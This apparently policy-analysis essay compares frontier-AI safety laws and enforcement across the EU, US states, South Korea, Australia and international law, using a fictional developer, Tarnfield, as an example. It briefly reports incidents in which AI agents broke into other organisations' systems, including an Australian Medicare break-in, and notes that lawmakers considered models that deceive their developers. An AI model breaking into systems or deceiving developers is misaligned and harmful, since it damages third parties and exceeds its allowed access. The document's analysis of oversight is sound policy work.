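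California reached a similar result by agreement. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required the company to make security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports this, citing Politico. Bonta had leverage because OpenAI needed his approval, which few companies will need.

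Under SB 53, any large developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. But a framework that a company wrote for its own use may not be clear enough for a court to apply. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating the law with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

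Such disputes are likely to recur. Suppose Tarnfield's framework promised "additional safeguards for models with high biological risk", and the company responded to a bad trial by adding a warning message. The attorney general might call that a breach, and Tarnfield could answer that a warning is a safeguard. A judge would have to interpret the company's wording without a regulator's definition.

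Even a statement that no AI law requires can have legal effects. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. If a court agrees, OpenAI could have to pay for breaking a voluntary promise.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government has shown that it can stop a model without a frontier-AI statute. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

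In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the legal publication Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems to describe the government's power accurately, although a true licensing system would have rules for how companies apply and what they must prove.

CSIS describes the June directive as a ban on access by people who are not US citizens. Online services rarely know their users' citizenship, which may explain why Americans lost access to the models too. Export controls are designed to regulate goods and technology that cross borders or reach foreign nationals, not to decide whether a model is safe. A model can also be dangerous when Americans use it.

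Export controls are nevertheless much more forceful than the frontier laws. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, while SB 53 provides only for fines. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual requirements for public consultation and from ordinary judicial review. A company can still argue, for example, that an order violates the Constitution, but it has far fewer ways to challenge the order than Tarnfield would have in the EU.

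It is hard to call a system fully voluntary when the same government has this power in reserve. OpenAI may have limited GPT-5.6 because it shared the government's concerns, or because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell which, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

### Certainty or speed?

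This kind of discretion lets governments act quickly, which is a good argument for it. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic three days after the company released Fable 5. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, governments would need to act in far less than five years.

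Discretion also helps with dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. When California's lawmakers wrote SB 53, they considered models that deceive their developers and models that kill people, but apparently not hundreds of agents breaking into another company without injuring anyone. The state had to use its Unfair Competition Law, whose broad wording could cover such a break-in.

But a company cannot easily obey a rule it learns about only when officials enforce it. If Tarnfield knew that a regulator would block any model that doubled a beginner's success in a biology trial, it could run the trial early and build its filter before the planned launch. Under a secret standard, it might spend the same money on the wrong precaution. The regulator could also treat its competitors differently for the same conduct, and a government could use a safety order to punish a company it disliked.

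The public needs certainty as well. Officials with complete discretion are as free to ignore a dangerous model as to stop it, and nobody can show that they failed to apply the rules. The AI Office has some of this freedom, because the AI Act mostly provides that the Commission "may" use its powers. But the Act at least lists those powers and the purpose of each, and companies that build on a model can file complaints about its provider.

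For most duties, the certainty of rules that lawmakers have debated in public seems worth the delay. A few months will rarely matter when companies are required to publish frameworks, keep records or protect model weights. The case for fast, discretionary action is strongest when a model is about to cause severe harm and officials cannot wait for a full investigation.

Lawmakers could write a narrow emergency power for that case. An authority might suspend a model immediately for up to 14 days, but would have to give the developer its reasons and publish as much of them as security allowed. It would need a judge's approval to extend the suspension. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, so under this rule the Commerce Department would have had to defend it in court by day 14. The judge would need security clearance and independent technical advice, because the best evidence might be a working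 method of attack.

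## Do enough countries share these duties to make them a common principle?

Many governments have addressed the safety of powerful AI models, enough to form a policy pattern, but few have placed binding duties on the companies that train them. Only the EU, South Korea and three US states seem to require developers by law to manage the severe risks of their most advanced models. Many more governments have endorsed the general idea in joint statements, but no treaty or customary rule yet obliges states to regulate frontier developers in this way.

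### What twenty jurisdictions have adopted

Schwab and colleagues looked for these duties outside the US and China, which host nearly all frontier developers. Their August 2026 study covers the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK in Europe; India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas. In June and July, five researchers searched official laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They found 382 provisions in 101 relevant documents, recorded where a completed search found nothing, and asked outside experts to check the results for each place.

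The study looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting dangerous uses and watching for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. According to its abstract, sixteen jurisdictions address at least three of these areas. The conclusion gives the number as fifteen, perhaps because the main table lists Taiwan as having evaluation rules, but according to the text it has none.

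Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 percent) are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions, not counting EU law for France and Germany.

Governments can also cover the same area in very different ways. The EU requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and Singapore publishes voluntary testing methods. All three count as covering evaluation. Across the sample, 136 provisions concern evaluation or verification, but only six are binding. Ninety of the 136 allow companies or agencies to assess themselves, and thirty provide for assessment by an independent third party.

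Most of these provisions name a kind of test without specifying what result would count as a failure. Only two documents, the EU's Code of Practice and a paper on the UK institute's methods, mention trials that measure how much a model helps a beginner, like the one run by Tarnfield, the fictional developer.

The totals are only a rough guide. The researchers usually made one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline can count for more than a short statute. They also based their four areas partly on the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. Publishing safety documents, the main duty in California, is not one of the four areas, so the study is a better test of shared safety duties than of shared transparency duties.

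Even with those limits, the gap between 16 jurisdictions and 22 percent is too large for the counting method to explain. Most of these governments cover the same topics, but far fewer impose the same obligations.

### South Korea's safety duties

The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But its evaluation chapter lists two binding provisions that apply to developers: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. The Korean text only partly resolves this conflict.

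Article 30 is a poor candidate for a binding duty. It mainly concerns government support for voluntary certification. It also directs companies that offer "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in healthcare or energy, to try to get it certified first, but a company that tried and failed would have complied. This provision also depends on how people use a system, not on how capable the model is.

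Article 32 of South Korea's act is closer to the European duty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, it covers operators of AI systems above a compute threshold. They must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties are binding, but they do not expressly require operators to test the model.

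The abstract is therefore defensible if "evaluation" means testing that the law explicitly requires. But it could mislead readers into thinking that only the EU makes developers examine their models' dangers. A developer could hardly assess whether its model might help someone make a biological weapon without testing the model.

The Korean duty differs from the European one in other ways. It falls on "AI business operators", which include companies that build products with someone else's AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the Korean categories do not correspond to the EU's "provider" and "deployer". Operators send the results to the ministry, and Article 32 does not require developers to publish a safety framework.

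South Korea's duty also covers fewer models than the EU's. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Schwab and colleagues explain that South Korea's enforcement decree covers only systems that are trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, use state-of-the-art technology, and could have a severe impact. If Tarnfield trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have to assess systemic risks for the EU but would have no duties under South Korea's Article 32. Because of the two conditions besides compute, the Korean duty may also cover fewer models than California's law does.

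The ministry can inspect a company's premises, demand data and order it to stop or correct a breach. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $21,000), which a company with €20 billion in annual turnover earns in about half a minute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a developer that skipped its risk assessment would be fined only if it then ignored an order to correct the breach. The order matters more than the fine, because suspending a popular service in South Korea could cost a developer far more than $21,000.

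The rules for incident reporting are unfinished. The Act requires a system for responding to incidents but creates no channel for reporting them to the government. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes draft rules from September 2025 that would require a report within seven days of a serious incident. A draft notice for operators above the compute threshold was still out for consultation when Schwab and colleagues wrote their study.

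South Korea is nevertheless the best evidence that these duties can spread beyond Europe and the US. It wrote its own law, which also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. Larger foreign operators must appoint a local representative who submits their safety results.

### Models, services and content

Many countries have binding rules on AI content or services that are easy to mistake for duties on model developers. Suppose someone uses a chatbot app to make a fake video of a candidate and posts it before an election. A content rule would forbid posting the video. A service rule might require the app to label it as AI-generated. A model duty would require the company that trained the underlying model to look for such dangers before release. Only the model duty resembles the frontier laws in the EU and California.

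| Jurisdiction | Binding duty on developers to manage severe model risks? | Main binding rules on services, content or use | Soft law and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Rules for high-risk systems, banned uses | Code of Practice |
| South Korea | Yes, for a narrow group of systems | Notices and labels for generative AI | Draft rules on incident reports |
| China | No separate duty for frontier models | Rules for public generative AI services | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |
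| Japan | No | None with penalties for AI developers | Guidance and procurement rules |
| UK | No | Online safety and criminal law | Testing by agreement |
| Brazil | No | Rules for courts, elections and crime | General AI bill |
| India | No | Rules for online intermediaries | National AI guidelines |
| Canada | No | Very few | Voluntary code and national strategy |

China is the hardest to classify. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and act against illegal content. If a service can influence public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

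These rules regulate training more extensively than anything in British or Canadian law, and they apply to a company that builds a model and offers it as a chatbot. But the Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, however powerful the model. They also mostly cover content and personal rights, while the Chinese government's guidance on dangers such as loss of control is in the 2024–2025 safety framework, which is soft law. China is therefore among the firmest supporters of a narrower principle, that governments may demand checks before an AI product reaches the public.

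Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires businesses to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. Schwab and colleagues found 25 relevant provisions in Japan, none of them in binding law. But a Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The legal texts may therefore understate how much pressure Japanese companies feel. A Californian developer that rarely deals with the ministries would probably feel less.

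The UK has 44 relevant provisions, more than most of the sample. Twelve are binding, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but none of these twelve places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but the UK still has no such law.

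The number of binding provisions a country has can be misleading. Brazil has 18, second only to the EU, but they deal with courts, election campaigns and crime. One requires courts to report harmful incidents with generative AI within 72 hours. It is unusually complete, with a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence, but it doesn't apply to AI developers. A general AI bill that would bind providers has been before Brazil's legislature for more than three years.

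India's only binding document covers online intermediaries, such as social media platforms, which lose their legal protection for users' content if they break the rules. Canada's proposed general AI law lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Canada now relies on a national strategy, a research institute and a voluntary code. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code has little influence because major frontier developers have not signed it.

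Some of the strictest proposals come from countries with small AI industries. Between them, bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile would require providers to carry out evaluations, assess risks and report incidents, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form because universities, companies and campaign groups had all opposed a version modelled closely on the EU's AI Act.

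### Australia's six planned duties

Australia may become the next country with binding duties. On 10 November 2026, its government announced six safety and security duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies would have to assess risks, publish safety frameworks, maintain security controls during development and deployment, accept independent evaluation of their models, and notify the government of incidents. A new regulator would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute and could impose "significant" penalties.

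The list looks much like the duties in Europe and the US states, with the important addition of independent evaluation. A firm Australian requirement for this would go further than the EU's Code of Practice, which allows exceptions to outside evaluation, and the Illinois audit, which doesn't test the model. Much depends on the drafting, though. Xinhua describes the plan as a duty to *allow* evaluation, which would achieve little unless somebody has the money and staff to do it.

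The plan also differs from most of the laws because it was a response to a specific incident, the Medicare break-in in June. OpenAI told the government about the break-in only months later. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the access and the delay "completely unacceptable", although the effect on government systems was minor. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that followed. One was to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches, which none of the frontier laws in Europe or the US states contains.

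None of this is binding in Australia yet. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* earlier reported that the government expected to introduce legislation for its planned AI standards in early 2027. By November, according to EconoTimes, it had set no date for the bill on frontier duties. Australia is therefore evidence of where policy is heading, but it does not yet count as a country with these duties in law.

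### The US federal position

The US matters especially to any common principle because most frontier developers are American. Congress has passed no general law requiring them to publish safety frameworks or manage catastrophic risks. The federal government's voluntary testing scheme and its use of export controls in June 2026 show that it wants influence over powerful models, but neither imposes a public, general duty on developers.

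Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome.

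An executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order was issued, and Illinois passed its stricter law the following July. But the order weakens the claim that the US as a country accepts these duties. The three state laws show that some American legislatures favour the duties, but the president has tried to limit the states' power to impose them.

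The three proposals in Congress that Hashim and colleagues consider serious, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, could change this, but none has become law. A federal statute would add the most important country to the pattern and cover developers in every state, but it could also reduce the duties that companies already have. For example, if Congress overrode state law and required only a published framework, developers would escape the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

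### Joint statements and the one AI treaty

A common principle exists if the term means a statement that governments endorse together. At Bletchley in 2023, 28 countries including the US and China agreed that developers of unusually powerful AI have a strong responsibility for its safety. But the later summit texts that won wider support said less about developers, so countries agree broadly only when the wording is very general.

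The UN process includes the most countries but has so far had the least to do with developers' duties. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, and all member states can discuss policy in the dialogue. Neither can require a government to pass a law.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He cannot bind member states, and his proposal suggests he thinks no such framework exists yet.

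The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues describe it as the only binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe can join, and the US, the UK and the EU signed on the first day.

The treaty includes both transparency and safety duties in general terms. Article 8 requires each party to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements suited to the context and the risks. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

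The treaty requires governments to do much less about private companies. Governments must apply it to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, Article 3 lets each government either apply the treaty's main obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". A government that chose the second option might rely on existing consumer and privacy law, and Tarnfield might notice no change.

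The treaty covers AI systems generally and doesn't single out frontier models. Schwab and colleagues found no reference in it to models that escape human control or help people make weapons of mass destruction. They concluded that the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed the treaty took on no duty specific to general-purpose AI by doing so. The treaty also doesn't cover activities that protect national security.

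Signing also commits a country to less than ratification, the formal step of agreeing to be bound. The treaty enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and even then it binds only the countries that have joined. The treaty has no court of its own and no fines, and its main enforcement tool is a conference of the parties, to which governments report what they have done.

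### Why similar laws do not create custom

Custom can bind countries to rules they never wrote into a treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out two requirements in its 2018 conclusions on identifying custom. There must be a general practice, and countries must accept that practice as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old.

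The duties on frontier developers do not yet meet the first part of the test. Such duties are in force in 28 countries, the 27 EU member states and South Korea, which is about 15 percent of the UN's 193 members, and a single law covers 27 of them. American state laws can count as US practice, because a country acts through its regional as well as its national authorities. But the Commission notes that inconsistent practice within a country may carry less weight, and the federal campaign against state AI laws is clearly inconsistent with those laws.

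The second part is harder. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom obliged Germany to accept a method of drawing sea boundaries that several other countries had used. The International Court of Justice disagreed. It required practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states most affected, and evidence that states had followed the method because they thought the law required it, since they might have chosen it simply for convenience.

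South Korea's stated reasons for its AI Act don show that it felt legally bound to adopt these duties. Article 1, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), sets out the policy goals of protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness. An official at the ICT ministry came closer to describing a shared rule when he told reporters that South Korea was working from "the most basic level of global consensus", as Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports, but a country can follow a consensus without feeling legally bound by it.

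The evidence would be better if a government claimed that another country had acted unlawfully by failing to regulate its developers. Australia could have made that claim after the Medicare breach, but Marles complained about OpenAI's conduct, and the government responded by planning its own law.

It also matters which states count as most affected. If they are the states that would have to regulate the developers, they include the US and China, and neither has a national frontier law like Europe's. Countries exposed to the harm could argue that they are just as affected, and nearly every country is exposed. Either way, it would be difficult to identify a custom that both the US and China had declined to follow.

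Two other legal routes could make these duties an international principle, but neither does so yet. One is "general principles of law", which international courts can apply and may derive from what national legal systems have in common, so parallel national laws are the right kind of evidence. But the principle has to appear across the world's different legal systems, and the Schwab study found no incident reporting duty in eight of its twenty jurisdictions. Courts have also used general principles mostly for basic ideas such as good faith, and a duty to publish a safety framework is far more specific.

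The other route starts from the International Court of Justice's 1949 ruling in the *Corfu Channel* case that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A government might breach that rule if it knew a developer's agents were repeatedly breaking into foreign computers and did nothing. The rule could require the government to take reasonable care, but would leave it free to decide how. A licence, a criminal investigation or a safety law might each be enough.

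Environmental law shows how national practice can become an international duty. The US began requiring environmental impact assessments for major federal projects in 1970, and many countries followed. Forty years later, in the *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice found the practice so widely accepted that international law now required an assessment where an industrial project might seriously harm another country. The court let each country decide what the assessment must contain.

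AI law could develop in the same way. A duty to assess a frontier model's risks to other countries seems most likely to become custom, because it appears in the EU and South Korean laws, in the American state laws and, in general terms, in the Council of Europe treaty. Details such as compute thresholds and 72-hour deadlines would probably stay national. But by 2010 many countries had practised environmental assessment for decades and several treaties covered it, while the oldest binding duties on frontier developers date from August 2025.

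### The sceptics

Leicht doubts that countries without a frontier developer can do much to constrain those that have one. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his case, the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act and will find it politically risky to enforce the rest against American companies. He also argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Europe's data protection rules spread while few foreign politicians were paying attention, and in his view AI gets too much attention for that to happen again. He thinks these countries should focus on how people and businesses use AI.

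Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 already concern a use of AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. The Medicare breach shows the limits of regulating use, because rules for Australian hospitals or businesses that use AI would not have covered an agent run by OpenAI itself. Leicht's political point is stronger, because neither the EU nor South Korea has yet shown that it can make an American developer change a model against the wishes of the US government. The EU is not known to have fined any provider, and the largest fine South Korea can impose is too small to matter much to a big company.

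In a 2026 paper that Schwab and colleagues discuss, the London think tank Chatham House argues that serious coordination will become possible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only if it can build on existing institutions. Its reasons are that private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry between states rules out binding commitments, and international institutions have no power to enforce them.

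The break-ins of 2026 were a small test of that prediction. They crossed borders, and a group of leaders soon called for mandatory testing. But Australia's response, the firmest so far, is only national. The Paris Call that followed in November is voluntary, and neither the US nor China has joined it. This fits Chatham House's view fairly well, although the incidents caused little damage and a worse one might have prompted a stronger response. The argument is also a reason to prepare the institutions before a worse incident happens.

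Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji (2026) ask who gets to write the rules. They argue that international AI governance has pushed aside the priorities of the "Global Majority", the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere where most people live. For example, eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty, five of them Latin American and none African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only after the text was final.

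This objection challenges the claim that the duties are common. A rule drafted in Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul may be a good one, but benefiting other countries' citizens does not make it common. The legal test for custom also requires representative practice. Okolo and Raji see national and regional strategies as the most promising way to correct the imbalance, and the Kenyan and Nigerian bills suggest that some of the excluded countries want strong duties on developers. Others may care more about affordable access, and a principle that offered them only safety documents might not interest them.

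### One report for several regulators

Governments could make their duties compatible without a treaty. Under mutual recognition, each regulator keeps its own law but accepts a document prepared for another. Suppose thieves stole a model's weights from Tarnfield in 2028, and Australia and South Korea had by then adopted their planned reporting rules. Tarnfield might have to report to the EU within five days, to South Korea within seven, and to Australia "rapidly". If all three accepted the same form, its staff could write one report by the earliest deadline and have more time to contain the damage.

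Officials could build on the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, which has 29 criteria, but they would still need to agree on what to report. The framework also doesn't help if a country never requires reporting. Schwab and colleagues found only three provisions in their whole sample that state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two come from the EU and the third is the Brazilian rule for courts.

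Countries will find it harder to accept each other's safety assessments than each other's forms. South Korea could reasonably accept a full EU model report in place of its own paperwork, because the Code of Practice asks for more detail than Article 32 does. The EU would have less reason to accept a Korean assessment that included no model tests. Recognition therefore tends to favour the stricter document, which is good for safety but gives the EU more influence over other countries' rules. Okolo and Raji's concern applies here too.

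Shared technical standards would help with this, because regulators could compare results as well as documents. If every country used the same biology trial, with the same tasks and number of participants, regulators in Seoul and Brussels could interpret Tarnfield's 14 percent the same way. But Europe has no official standard for general-purpose models yet, and the study found that governments rarely specify what counts as passing a test. Experts would have to settle these scientific questions before diplomats could make much progress.

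Smaller countries could also use the EU's powers indirectly. Iradukunda, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, suggests that a country could record serious incidents using the Code's categories of harm and share the records with the AI Office, which can investigate a provider and restrict its model. Kenya, for example, could pass on evidence about a model that it has no power to inspect. The AI Office could act only if the model fell under EU law, and Kenya would have no say in whether it did. Iradukunda acknowledges that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements.

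Government purchasing is another option, which even Leicht takes seriously. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires checks before a generative AI system goes into service and again after a major model update. It binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government. But if the governments of several large economies asked their suppliers for the same evidence, developers in any country would have a commercial reason to produce it.

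Countries can take some of the most useful steps on their own. Eleven of the jurisdictions in the study have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The British or Japanese legislature could give its own regulators that power and require developers to hand over the test results the regulators need.
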